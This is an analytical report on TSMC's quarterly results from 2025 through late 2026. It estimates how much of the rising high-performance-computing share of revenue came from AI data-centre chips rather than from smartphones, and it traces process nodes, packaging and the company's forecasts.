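Most of the dip was seasonal. Apple launches its main new iPhones in September, and TSMC makes the chips for them in the months before and after. Smartphone revenue rose 19% in the third quarter (*Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025) and another 11% in the fourth. If smartphone revenue had stayed at its second-quarter level, HPC would have made up about 60% of revenue at the end of the year too.

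HPC revenue in dollars, however, was only about 3% higher in the fourth quarter than in the second, after rising by about a fifth between the first and second. Normal growth would have offset some of the iPhone effect. Weak demand is an unlikely cause, since Wei said on the October call that AI demand was stronger than TSMC had thought three months earlier. The shortage of packaging and memory is a better explanation, though TSMC did not explain the slowdown.

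The dip also makes the next rise look larger. HPC's share of revenue rose six percentage points, from 55% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 61% in the first quarter of 2026, but it was only two points higher than in the first quarter of 2025.

### What TSMC forecast for 2029

TSMC repeatedly raised its forecasts during this period. In January 2025 it expected revenue to grow by close to a mid-twenties percentage that year, according to Quartr's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSM) Q4 2024 earnings summary*. By October it expected growth close to the mid-thirties, and revenue grew 35.9% in dollars for the year.

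Early in 2025, TSMC expected its revenue from AI accelerators to grow at an annual rate in the mid-40s percent from 2024 to 2029. In October, Wei said the outlook was a little better than that and called the current numbers "insane". In January 2026, TSMC raised the forecast to a rate approaching the mid-to-high 50s and said it expected total revenue to grow by close to 25% a year over the same five years.

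Those two rates imply a share of revenue for accelerators in 2029, which TSMC did not state. The calculation below assumes accelerator growth of 56% and a 15% share for accelerators in 2024.

| | 2024 (US$ billion) | Growth per year | Multiple after five years | 2029 (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | 13.5 | 56% | 1.56⁵ = 9.2 | 125 |
| Total revenue | 90 | 25% | 1.25⁵ = 3.05 | 275 |
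| Everything except accelerators | 76.5 | 14% (implied) | 1.96 | 150 |

Accelerators would bring in $125 billion of TSMC's $275 billion in revenue in 2029. Their share would rise from about one-seventh to 45%, and they would supply 60% of the company's growth. The 2029 share depends on how TSMC's vague percentages are read. A starting share of 14% and growth of 55% a year would give 41%, while 16% and 58% would give 52%. At the earlier growth rate of 45%, accelerators would have brought in about $87 billion in 2029, so the January revision added nearly $40 billion to the projection for that year.

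If HPC other than accelerators keeps its 2025 share of TSMC's non-accelerator revenue, just under half, HPC as a whole would reach about 72% of TSMC's revenue in 2029.

TSMC's revenue grew 35.9% in 2025, and the company forecast growth of close to 30% for 2026. To meet its forecast of 25% average annual growth from 2025 to 2029, it would then need to grow only about 20% a year from 2027 to 2029. The forecast for accelerator revenue is harder to meet, because after growing by roughly 63% in 2025, that revenue would still have to grow by about 54% a year for four more years.

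Analysts also expected Nvidia to stay ahead of Apple. MacRumors' *Nvidia Overtakes Apple as TSMC's Biggest Customer* (2026) reported estimates that Nvidia would account for $33 billion, or 22%, of TSMC's 2026 revenue, and Apple for $27 billion, or 18%. These estimates imply total revenue of $150 billion, below the roughly $159 billion TSMC forecast. They also imply that Apple's payments would rise by 30% in 2026, after rising by 3% in 2025. The analysts made these estimates before TSMC published its customer figures, and probably started from too high a number for Apple.

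TSMC bases its long-range forecast largely on what its buyers tell it. Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked in January whether AI might be a bubble, and Wei said he was nervous too, with more than $50 billion of capital spending planned for the year. He had spent three or four months talking to customers and to all the cloud companies. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked that they could afford their orders. These checks are useful, but the cloud companies were competing for scarce capacity and had good reason to sound confident. Asked whether the chip industry could have three, four or five good years in a row, Wei said he did not know.

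## The results of April 2026 and what made up the 61%

On 16 April, TSMC reported first-quarter 2026 revenue of $35.9 billion, up 40.6% from a year earlier, and net income of NT$572.48 billion, up 58.3%. High-performance computing (HPC) rose to 61% of revenue, from 55% in the previous quarter. A mostly seasonal fall in phone chip sales accounts for about two points of that six-point rise. Chips for AI data centres probably made up about half of the 61%, though the published figures are consistent with anything from three-tenths to seven-tenths of it.

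### Revenue and profit

| | First quarter of 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (US$ billion) | 25.5 | 33.7 | 35.9 |
| Revenue (NT$ billion) | 839.3 | 1,046.1 | 1,134.1 |
| Gross profit (NT$ billion) | 493.4 | 652.0 | 751.3 |
| Gross margin | 58.8% | 62.3% | 66.2% |
| Operating margin | 48.5% | 54.0% | 58.1% |
| Net income (NT$ billion) | 361.6 | 505.7 | 572.5 |

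Revenue was just above TSMC's January forecast of $34.6–35.8 billion. Gross margin, forecast at 63–65%, was the bigger surprise. On TSMC's April call, Huang attributed the margin's rise from the previous quarter to lower costs, fuller factories and a more favourable exchange rate.

TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was NT$295 billion higher than a year earlier, but the cost of making the chips was only NT$37 billion higher, so 87% of the extra revenue became gross profit. Depreciation is the main reason. According to TSMC's accounts, the depreciation included in production costs fell from NT$161.6 billion to NT$151.4 billion, even though revenue rose by a third. It dropped from 19.3% of revenue to 13.3%, which explains about six of the 7.4 percentage points that gross margin gained over the year.

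That help was temporary. In January Huang expected depreciation for the whole of 2026 to rise by a high-teens percentage as the 2 nm lines started up. After such a low first quarter, that would require depreciation in the other three quarters to average about 30% more than in the first.

Higher prices also added to revenue. MacroMicro (2026), an economic research service, credited the quarter's growth to strong HPC demand and price increases on advanced nodes. Culpium, citing unnamed sources, reported that Wei had told Apple in August 2025 to expect its largest price rise in years. Huang said in January that price rises over the last few years had only just covered inflation in tools, materials and wages. Price rises on advanced nodes affect phone chips as well as AI chips, so they would have changed TSMC's total revenue more than HPC's share of it.

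### Categories and process nodes

| Category | Share, fourth quarter of 2025 | Share, first quarter of 2026 | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 55% | 61% | +20% |
| Smartphone | 32% | 26% | −11% |
| Internet of Things | 5% | 6% | +12% |
| Automotive | 5% | 4% | −7% |
| Digital consumer electronics | 1% | 1% | +28% |
| Others | 2% | 2% | not given |

The changes are in New Taiwan dollars. Huang did not mention the "others" category on the call. Its first-quarter share comes from the investment research firm Zacks, and its fourth-quarter share is 100% minus the shares of the other five categories.

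HPC revenue rose by about NT$116 billion from the previous quarter, which made up for the fall in phone chips and exceeded the NT$88 billion rise in TSMC's total revenue. Consumer electronics grew fastest, at 28%, but the segment is so small that this added only about NT$3 billion.

Chips made on the 3 nm process brought in 25% of wafer revenue, 5 nm chips 36% and 7 nm chips 13%. Together they made up 74%, down from 77% a quarter earlier, even though HPC's share had risen. The 3 nm share fell the most, from 28% to 25%. Phone chips use a lot of 3 nm capacity, and their sales had just dropped.

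Most of the growth in AI chips must therefore have come from something other than higher 3 nm sales. If wafers made up 86% of TSMC's revenue in the fourth quarter, as they did across 2025, then revenue from 3 nm wafers fell from about NT$252 billion that quarter to NT$246 billion in the next. Revenue from 5 nm wafers, which Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use, rose from about NT$315 billion to NT$351 billion. Non-wafer revenue, which includes CoWoS packaging, rose from about NT$147 billion to NT$166 billion. Some HPC customers may also have taken 3 nm wafers that phone companies no longer needed, which would not change the 3 nm total.

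TSMC's results had no separate line for 2 nm, the company's newest node, although volume production had begun in the fourth quarter of 2025. Inventory grew from 74 days' worth to 80, which Huang linked to the start of 2 nm production and strong demand for 3 nm chips.

### How HPC's share rose from 55% to 61%

In US dollars, HPC revenue rose from about $18.5 billion to $21.9 billion between the two quarters. Smartphone revenue fell from about $10.8 billion to $9.3 billion, and all other revenue rose from $4.4 billion to $4.7 billion.

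If smartphone revenue had stayed at $10.8 billion, TSMC's total revenue would have been $37.4 billion and HPC's share about 59%. By this calculation, HPC's own growth added nearly four points to its share, and the fall in smartphone revenue added a little over two. Doing the calculation in the opposite order gives almost the same result. If HPC revenue had stayed at $18.5 billion while smartphone revenue fell, HPC's share would have risen to 57%.

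Both versions assume that phone and HPC orders are independent, which may not be true when TSMC's factories are full. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* describes smartphones as a buffer for overflow AI demand, based on work by the research firm SemiAnalysis. If phone companies had kept buying at the fourth-quarter rate, TSMC might have had fewer wafers for HPC customers, and HPC's share would have been below 59%. This effect was probably small in early 2026, since Blackwell still used 5 nm while the newest phone chips used 3 nm. Wei said in April that TSMC did not favour some customers over others.

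Seasonality alone is enough to explain the 11% fall in TSMC's smartphone revenue in 2026. This revenue usually drops after the iPhone peak, and it fell more in the two previous years, by 16% in the first quarter of 2024 and 22% in the first quarter of 2025, according to Statementdog's transcript, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2025). TSMC (2025) blamed "smartphone seasonality" for the weaker start to 2025.

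Memory chips, which phones and PCs need, had become much more expensive. In January Wei expected almost no growth in the number of phones and PCs sold in 2026. By April he had seen "a little bit softer market", especially for cheaper devices. But TSMC makes the processors for most high-end phones, whose buyers are less sensitive to price, and he said those phones were still doing well.

TSMC's phone revenue was about 30% higher in dollars than in the first quarter of 2025, so memory prices probably didn't seriously hurt its phone business. They may have reduced phone chip sales somewhat, but they don't explain much of HPC's rise to 61%.

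### Why the share rose only two points in a year

HPC had already reached 59% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 60% in the second, so the 61% of early 2026 was a record by one point. HPC revenue grew by about 45% over the year, but its share rose only slightly because the rest of TSMC's business grew almost as fast.

| | First quarter of 2024 to first quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 |
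|---|---|---|
| HPC share of revenue | 46% to 59% | 59% to 61% |
| Growth in total revenue (US$) | 35% | 41% |
| Growth in HPC revenue, approx. | 74% | 45% |
| Growth in smartphone revenue, approx. | 0% | 31% |
| Growth in all revenue except HPC, approx. | 3% | 34% |

Bamboo Works' *TSMC’s profit jumps in first quarter, unaffected by tariff impact* gives the shares for 2024. The growth rates by category are calculated from each category's share and TSMC's total revenue in dollars.

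In the first quarter of 2025, HPC brought in $1.44 for each dollar from TSMC's other categories. A year later it brought in $1.56. This ratio rose only 9% because revenue from the other categories grew 34% while HPC revenue grew 45%. If the other categories had grown 3%, as they did the year before, the same HPC revenue would have been 67% of the total instead of 61%.

HPC supplied two-thirds of TSMC's growth over the year, about $6.8 billion of $10.4 billion, so the small change in its share does not mean that AI demand was levelling off. After falling from 54% to 41% the year before, the other categories' combined share fell only to 39%, mainly because of a recovery in phone chips, helped by demand for expensive phones and probably by higher prices. HPC's growth had slowed from 74%, but its base was much larger, so it added slightly more dollars in the year to early 2026 than in the year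 before.

### Nvidia's 19% and TSMC's AI figure

Nvidia accounted for 19% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, at least as much as the "high-teens" share for all designers' accelerators combined. The year before, Nvidia's share had been smaller than the share for all accelerators.

| Share of TSMC's revenue | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators from all designers | mid-teens (14–16%) | high-teens (17–19%) |
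| Everything Nvidia bought | 12% | 19% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 2 to 4 | −2 to 0 |

The likeliest explanation is that Nvidia also buys PC graphics chips, network chips and CPUs, which count as HPC but not as accelerator revenue.

These other Nvidia purchases must have been at least as large in 2025 as TSMC's revenue from everyone else's accelerators. That revenue is uncertain, but *The Reordering To AI/HPC*, by the market research firm Creative Strategies, forecast that Broadcom would pay TSMC about $12 billion in 2026, up 132%, mainly because of Google's TPU. That implies about $5 billion in 2025, or 4% of TSMC's revenue, although some of it was for Broadcom's own network chips. AMD's and Amazon's accelerators would add to the total.

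If other designers' accelerators brought in 3–6% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, Nvidia's other chips brought in roughly 3–8%. That would be $4 billion to $10 billion, or one-sixth to two-fifths of what Nvidia paid TSMC. The lower half of that range seems more plausible, since accelerators are Nvidia's main business.

Nvidia's payments to TSMC rose by about $12 billion in 2025, while TSMC's accelerator revenue rose by only about $8.5 billion. Rounding in the percentages behind the second figure could raise it, but to less than $11 billion. Other designers probably didn't buy fewer accelerators than in 2024, so Nvidia's purchases of other chips probably grew by billions of dollars. Nvidia launched a new generation of PC graphics chips early in 2025 and sold many of its Blackwell accelerators in complete racks with its own CPUs and network switches, both of which could have contributed to that growth.

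Packaging is a less likely explanation. If TSMC left it out of accelerator revenue, Nvidia's payments for CoWoS would count toward Nvidia's 19% but not toward the high-teens figure. But the wafer and packaging estimates for 2025 suggest that TSMC includes it. Packaging's share of revenue also grew by only about two points that year, too little to account for most of the change since 2024.

TSMC includes memory controllers in its accelerator revenue, but memory manufacturers can buy them directly, so some of that revenue may not have come from Nvidia or any other accelerator designer.

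TSMC's accelerator figure therefore misses a substantial amount of spending on AI data centres, even within Nvidia's own orders. Nvidia's 19% is too broad a measure of AI because it includes chips for gaming PCs.

### How much of the 61% was AI

An estimate of AI's share of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 needs two numbers:

- **A**, the share of TSMC's revenue that came from AI accelerators
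- **f**, the fraction of all other HPC chips that went into AI data centres

AI's total share of revenue is then A + f × (61% − A).

In 2025, accelerators made up roughly 18% of TSMC's revenue and HPC made up 58%, so accelerators were about 31% of HPC. If accelerators were only 17% of revenue, the bottom of the high-teens range, they were 29% of HPC. If that lower proportion held in the first quarter of 2026, when HPC was 61% of revenue, accelerators made up about 18% of revenue.

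But accelerators were probably growing faster than the rest of HPC. If they were already 31% of HPC in the first quarter of 2025, they brought in about $4.7 billion that quarter. In April Wei said long-term growth in accelerator revenue was heading towards the high 50s in percent a year. Growth of 58% would bring accelerator revenue to $7.4 billion, or 21% of TSMC's revenue, in the first quarter of 2026.

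The highest of the three figures assumes that accelerators were 31% of HPC revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 and accounted for all of HPC's growth in the next quarter. That would put them at $9.1 billion, or 25% of TSMC's revenue. They could have exceeded that only if sales of other HPC chips fell. This is possible because the PC market is softening, but Wei's account of strong demand for other data-centre chips makes it less likely.

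There is much less to go on for the second number. The available evidence covers three kinds of chip:

- **Network chips.** In January Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked about demand outside AI, including networking and ordinary servers. Wei replied that people call these chips non-AI but "actually they're related to AI", because data centres need network switches to connect their accelerators. He said that this business was growing very strongly. TSMC publishes no amount for it.
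- **Server processors.** TSMC cannot tell which CPUs go into AI servers. Needham's Charles Shi pointed out in April that Nvidia had recently added more CPUs to its planned Vera Rubin systems, the successors to Blackwell, so the number going into AI data centres was probably rising.
- **PC and tablet chips.** Apple's Mac processors count as HPC, as Culpium notes. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that the iPhone's share of the wafers Apple buys has fallen from 74% to 57%. If the remaining 43% cost about the same per wafer, it would have come to about 7% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. That is an upper limit for Apple's HPC chips, because it includes chips for watches and earphones.

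Accelerators, Nvidia's other chips and Apple's computer chips together would have made up between 21% and 33% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. HPC made up 58%, so at least 25 percentage points have no public breakdown. They cover AMD's and Intel's processors, game consoles, base stations, network chips from companies such as Broadcom and Marvell, and the server processors that cloud companies design for themselves. Only some of these chips go into AI data centres.

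| Estimate for the first quarter of 2026 | Accelerators (A) | Fraction of other HPC chips in AI data centres (f) | AI share of revenue | AI revenue (US$ billion) | AI share of HPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18% | none | 18% | 6.4 | 30% |
| Middle | 21% | one-quarter | 31% | 11.1 | 51% |
| High | 25% | one-half | 43% | 15.4 | 70% |

The low estimate is best treated as a minimum because it leaves out all network chips and CPUs, some of which certainly went into AI data centres. However, it is the closest of the three estimates to TSMC's own definition of AI revenue.

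The middle estimate adds ten points for other chips. Nvidia's network chips and data-centre CPUs could plausibly account for three to five of these, and switches and processors from other designers would make up the rest. The one-quarter figure is a judgement, and each further tenth would add four points to AI's share of revenue.

The high estimate leaves only 18% of revenue, or about $6.5 billion a quarter, for every other HPC product: PCs, tablets, consoles, PC graphics cards, ordinary servers and base stations. Apple's computers alone might account for a third of that. This remainder equals $26 billion a year, compared with $10 billion for all of TSMC's HPC revenue in 2019, when AI chips were a minor product. The chips in PCs and servers have since moved to more expensive nodes. The high estimate is possible, but a much higher AI share would imply that the ordinary computing business had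 hardly grown for years.

The middle figure of 31% is therefore the most reasonable single estimate, give or take about ten points. By that estimate, TSMC earned more from AI data centres than from smartphones in early 2026, but about half of its HPC revenue had little to do with AI.

### Who used the 3 nm and CoWoS capacity

TSMC does not publish how it divides up its factory capacity. Research firms estimate the split from what they know of chip sales, designs and suppliers.

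SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* found that consumer electronics had driven demand for TSMC's 3 nm capacity up to 2026. SemiAnalysis expected AI to make up most of that demand during 2026, because all the main accelerator families were moving to 3 nm at about the same time. Nvidia's Rubin uses 3NP instead of Blackwell's 4NP, Google's TPUs move to a version of 3 nm called N3E, and Amazon's Trainium3 also uses 3 nm. AMD had already moved to 3 nm with its MI350, and planned to make the MI400's main computing chips at 2 nm and its supporting chips at 3 nm. The Decoder reported that SemiAnalysis thought accelerators could take 86% of 3 nm capacity by 2027.

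SemiAnalysis builds its accelerator estimates from supply-chain data on the number of wafers entering production, packaging volumes, the proportion of good chips, and the type and amount of memory in each product. It then ties these data to shipments and prices for individual accelerators. This method should catch changes in production before they appear in TSMC's revenue. But the firm sells the full model only to institutional customers, so most readers cannot check its assumptions. The figures for 2026 and 2027 were also forecasts.

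AI probably did not yet account for most of TSMC's 3 nm revenue in the first quarter. 3 nm wafers brought in about $7.8 billion, half of which is $3.9 billion. Total accelerator revenue was $7.4 billion by the middle estimate above, and the earlier calculations for 2025 suggest that at most half of that comes from silicon rather than packaging. Accelerator silicon would then have brought in at most $3.7 billion across all nodes, and much of that still came from Blackwell, which is made on 5 nm. 3 nm's share of revenue also fell when phone sales dipped, which suggests that phones still mattered more to that node than AI did.

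However, TSMC's own plans support the direction SemiAnalysis described. When Haas Liu of Bank of America asked what was driving demand for 3 nm, Wei said it was HPC and AI. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once the node reaches its target size, but it made an exception for 3 nm and planned new production in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan between 2027 and 2028.

Epoch AI uses a narrower, published method that counts only the wafers used for accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. It puts their share of advanced wafers in 2025 at 12%. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's figure of a majority of 3 nm demand because the two cover different nodes and periods. Epoch AI combines 3 nm with the larger 5 nm family, whose other customers include makers of phones, PCs and servers. SemiAnalysis was describing 3 nm alone, in the year when accelerators were moving to it. Epoch AI also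 leaves out network chips and CPUs, so its 12% does not cover all the wafers that AI data centres used.

Use of CoWoS packaging was much more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the same four designers took more than 90% of it in 2025. Consumer products had never used much CoWoS, so no comparable shift away from them was possible. AI designers therefore competed mainly with one another for packaging, while for 3 nm wafers they also competed with Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel.

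Creative Strategies looked at revenue instead, and expected Nvidia's payments to TSMC to grow 47% in 2026 and Apple's to grow 20%. Applied to the 2025 figures in TSMC's accounts, those rates would give about $34 billion for Nvidia and $25 billion for Apple. Broadcom would rise from seventh to fourth among TSMC's customers. Revenue is a poor guide to how many wafers each company uses, because Nvidia and Broadcom also pay for expensive packaging that a phone chip does not need. But the forecast suggests that custom chips, mainly Google's, would supply a growing part of TSMC's AI revenue in 2026, after a year in which Nvidia alone accounted for the rise in HPC's share.

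## April to December 2026: from 61% to 68%

TSMC's quarterly revenue rose from $35.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $40.2 billion in the second and $46.7 billion in the third. Over the same quarters, the share from high-performance computing (HPC) rose from 61% to 66% and then 68%, while the smartphone share fell from 26% to 22% and then 21%. HPC accounted for $9.9 billion of the $10.8 billion increase in quarterly revenue between the first and third quarters. TSMC's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was slightly higher than for all of 2025.

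### Results for the second and third quarters

| | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (US$ billion) | 35.9 | 40.2 | 46.7 |
| HPC share | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Smartphone share | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| HPC revenue, approx. (US$ billion) | 21.9 | 26.5 | 31.8 |
| Smartphone revenue, approx. (US$ billion) | 9.3 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| All other revenue, approx. (US$ billion) | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
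| Gross margin | 66.2% | 67.7% | 66.4% |
| Net income (NT$ billion) | 572.5 | 706.5 | 763.1 |

The second-quarter shares come from TSMC's July call, and the third-quarter results come from 黃 (2026), *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. Because of rounding, HPC could account for anywhere from 87% to 95% of the growth.

In the second quarter HPC revenue grew by more than TSMC's total revenue did, because phone revenue fell 4%. In the third quarter phone revenue rose 10%, HPC revenue 22% and automotive revenue 23%, though automotive was only 4% of the total.

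Net income rose 8% in the third quarter, while revenue in New Taiwan dollars rose 17.6%, because second-quarter income had included a gain of NT$63 billion on shares in Vanguard, a smaller Taiwanese chipmaker. Without that gain, earnings per share would have risen about 18%, in line with revenue. Gross margin fell because TSMC was starting up its 2 nm lines. Huang had expected this to lower it by three to four percentage points in the second half of the year.

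### Why HPC's share rose so quickly

In the third quarter of 2025, orders for new iPhones pushed HPC's share of revenue down from 60% to 57%. In the same quarter of 2026, the share rose two points to 68%, 11 points higher than a year earlier. In the first quarter of 2026, it had been only two points higher than a year earlier.

| Growth from a year earlier (US$) | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
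|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 41% | 34% | 41% |
| HPC revenue, approx. | 45% | 47% | 68% |
| Smartphone revenue, approx. | 31% | 9% | −1% |
| All revenue except HPC, approx. | 34% | 14% | 5% |

HPC revenue grew faster, but the slowdown in TSMC's other revenue did more to raise HPC's share. If both had kept growing at their first-quarter rates, HPC would have made up about 59% of revenue in the third quarter. HPC's faster growth alone would have raised that to 62% or 63%, and the slowdown in other revenue alone would have raised it to 65%.

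Phone revenue was therefore roughly flat over the year. The 10% rise was over one quarter, not over a year as *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff* (Deutscher, 2026) reports.

Wei told analysts in July that rising component prices and an uncertain economy were hurting consumer products and other price-sensitive markets. He repeated this in October and said that TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027 as a result. Timing may also have contributed, because TSMC's sales jumped in October and some of that jump probably came from phone chips that would have counted towards the third quarter in another year. A wafer shortage could have had the same effect as weak demand if HPC customers took capacity that phone companies wanted, but TSMC has published nothing that would distinguish the two.

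### 3 nm and 2 nm chips

TSMC's two newest nodes accounted for about four-fifths of its revenue growth between the first and third quarters. The amounts below assume that wafer sales stayed at 85% of total revenue, as in the first quarter.

| | Share of wafer revenue, first quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change in revenue, first to third quarter, approx. (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
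| 2 nm | not listed | 3% | 8% | +3.2 |
| 3 nm | 25% | 30% | 33% | +5.5 |
| 5 nm | 36% | 33% | 28% | about 0 |
| 7 nm | 13% | 11% | 10% | about 0 |
| Older nodes | 26% | 23% | 21% | +0.4 |
| Packaging, masks and other non-wafer revenue | – | – | – | +1.6 |

Revenue from 3 nm wafers grew by about 70% in two quarters. Phone chips had been the main product on that node, but TSMC's phone revenue rose by only about $0.5 billion over the same period, so most of the extra 3 nm revenue almost certainly came from HPC. This fits SemiAnalysis's forecast that accelerators would move to 3 nm in 2026, though some of the increase may have come from processors for PCs and servers, which use the same node.

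The 5 nm family, which had accounted for most of the AI growth in 2024 and 2025, stopped growing. Nvidia's move from Blackwell to Rubin could explain this, but so could a lack of capacity. In July, Wei said that TSMC was still converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm wafers, and that its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines were sharing capacity.

Sales of 2 nm chips first appeared in the second quarter and reached about $3.2 billion in the third. TSMC has not named the buyers. According to 张's Chinese transcript of the October call, in *台积电法说会*, Wei said demand came from both smartphones and HPC, including AI, and that annual 2 nm capacity would more than double in 2027.

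Apple is the most likely large early buyer of 2 nm chips. Its phone processors have usually been among the first chips made on a new TSMC node, and 2 nm sales rose sharply while TSMC was making chips for the autumn iPhones. AMD is another candidate because its MI400 accelerator uses 2 nm chips.

The new 2 nm node helped HPC grow, whether phone companies or HPC customers took most of the wafers. From the second quarter to the third, 2 nm revenue rose by about $2.2 billion, while all phone revenue rose by only $1.0 billion. If phone companies took most of the new wafers, they were mainly replacing 3 nm chips with 2 nm ones, which freed their old 3 nm capacity for HPC customers. If HPC customers took most of them, 2 nm was adding directly to HPC revenue.

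Packaging was still a bottleneck in July, when Wei said that TSMC's tight packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth. When Arthur Lai of Macquarie asked about EMIB-T, Intel's competing packaging method, Wei welcomed the method, since a chip that Intel packages can still start as a TSMC wafer. TSMC would lose the packaging revenue on such a chip, but it could sell more wafers.

### Central processors and network chips

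In July Wei singled out central processors (CPUs) as a new source of demand. Much of an AI agent's work, such as running code, searching files and calling other programs, is done by CPUs rather than accelerators. Laura Chen of Citigroup asked how growth in CPUs compared with growth in accelerators. Wei gave no numbers, but said both use the same leading-edge technologies and TSMC was working with customers on how to divide the wafers between them. More wafers for CPUs can therefore mean fewer for accelerators, at least until new factories open.

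By October, Wei was also citing a growing need for network chips. He described accelerators as the foundation of AI demand, with CPUs for agents and network chips adding to it. He expected open-source AI models to increase demand for advanced chips by making AI cheaper to use.

Only some of this growth enters TSMC's narrower measure of AI sales.

| Source of growth in 2026 | Counts as HPC revenue | Counts as AI accelerator revenue |
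|---|---|---|
| Data-centre GPUs and custom AI chips, at 3 nm or 2 nm | Yes | Yes |
| CoWoS packaging for those chips | Presumably | Probably |
| CPUs in AI data centres | Yes | No |
| Network chips in AI data centres | Yes | No |
| Phone processors at 2 nm | No | No |

AI also increases demand for some chips that analysts rarely associate with it. In July, when Felix Pan of KGI Securities asked about older nodes, Wei said that only AI-related products were in short supply there. His main example was power-management chips, which AI data centres need in large numbers and which TSMC makes on technologies such as 90 nm and 0.18 micron. TSMC's definition of AI accelerator revenue also excludes these chips.

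### How fast accelerator revenue was growing

TSMC did not disclose its accelerator revenue for 2026, but it can be roughly estimated from the growth in HPC revenue. Accelerators made up about 31% of HPC revenue in 2025. If that share held in the third quarter of 2025, accelerators brought in about $5.9 billion that quarter and other HPC chips about $13.0 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, total HPC revenue was $31.8 billion. How much of that came from accelerators depends on how fast revenue from other HPC chips grew.

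| Growth of other HPC chips over the year | AI accelerator revenue, third quarter of 2026 (US$ billion) | Growth of accelerator revenue | Share of TSMC's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 9.2 | 58% | 20% |
| 50% | 12.2 | 109% | 26% |
| 30% | 14.8 | 154% | 32% |

The first row assumes that accelerator revenue grew at the rate in TSMC's long-range forecast, a percentage in the high 50s each year. Revenue from all other HPC chips combined would then have had to grow 73%, which is hard to believe because they include PC processors and game console chips, and consumer demand was weak that year. Accelerator revenue was very probably growing much faster than the forecast rate by the third quarter, and may well have doubled.

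The third row uses the 2025 growth of HPC revenue from customers other than Nvidia. It probably underestimates revenue from the other chips, since demand for CPUs and network chips picked up in 2026. The middle row is a reasonable compromise. If a quarter of the other HPC chips also went into AI data centres, as in the middle estimate for the first quarter, AI made up about 37% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, up from 31%. This estimate is at least as uncertain as the earlier one, and the true figure could be ten percentage points higher or lower.

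### Forecasts for 2026 and 2029

TSMC raised its growth forecast for 2026 at each of the three calls after January.

| Call | Forecast growth in 2026 revenue (US$) | Implied 2026 revenue (US$ billion) | Forecast yearly growth in AI accelerator revenue, 2024 to 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | close to 30% | about 159 | approaching the mid-to-high 50s of percent |
| April | above 30% | more than 159 | towards the higher 50s |
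| July | slightly above 40% | a little over 171 | stronger than before, no number |
| October | about 44% | about 176 | probably higher than the mid-to-high 50s, no number |

The April forecast appears in MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. The largest increase came in July, when TSMC also raised its capital budget for the year to $60–64 billion. The October forecast involved less guesswork because three quarters were already over. TSMC's reported revenue plus its fourth-quarter forecast gives growth of 43% to 45%.

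Wei became less precise about accelerators as he became more optimistic. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked in July whether TSMC was ready to revise its five-year growth rate. Wei said it was "stronger and stronger and stronger", but he could not give a number because it kept rising. When Laura Chen asked again in October, Wei said of the earlier forecast that "it probably will be higher", according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026).

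Over five years, growth of 60% a year instead of 56% would raise accelerator revenue in 2029 from $125 billion to about $142 billion.

TSMC's January forecast for total revenue, which implies about $275 billion in 2029, now looks low. If revenue reaches $176 billion in 2026, it would need to grow only 16% a year to get there, less than half the pace of 2025 or 2026. Such a slowdown is possible, but it would be odd for TSMC to expect one while building factories as quickly as it can. 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction in October and was in talks with Terafab, the chipmaking project of Tesla and SpaceX. Wei still could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would narrow or widen, because customers kept raising their orders.

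These forecasts still rest mainly on customers' plans. Wei said in July that he believed each customer was telling the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Each customer plans to gain market share, and they cannot all succeed, so their combined orders overstate what the market will need. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate and checks whether data centres will be ready for the chips. By October it had sent teams to inspect construction and power supply at data centres in the United States, and Wei was satisfied with what they found.

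Those inspections address one risk, that chips will sit in warehouses because the buildings or the electricity are late. They are much weaker evidence of whether AI services will earn enough to pay for the next round of orders. Wei expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but was not sure whether it would dip before then.

### The October share fall and the latest sales

TSMC forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3–54.3 billion. The midpoint, $53.3 billion, would be 14% above the third quarter and 58% above the fourth quarter of 2025. It was about 6% more than analysts had expected, according to 张. TSMC expected gross margin to stay at 65–67%, held back by 2 nm and the higher costs of its overseas factories.

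TSMC's shares nevertheless fell 2% in Taipei on 15 October, the day of the results, to NT$2,440. The results are unlikely to be the reason, because the Taipei stock market closes at 1.30 pm and investors don't hear TSMC's new guidance until its earnings call, which starts at 2 pm. In overnight trading the US-listed shares fell nearly 3% at one point, but recovered to a loss of 0.6% as details of the results came out.

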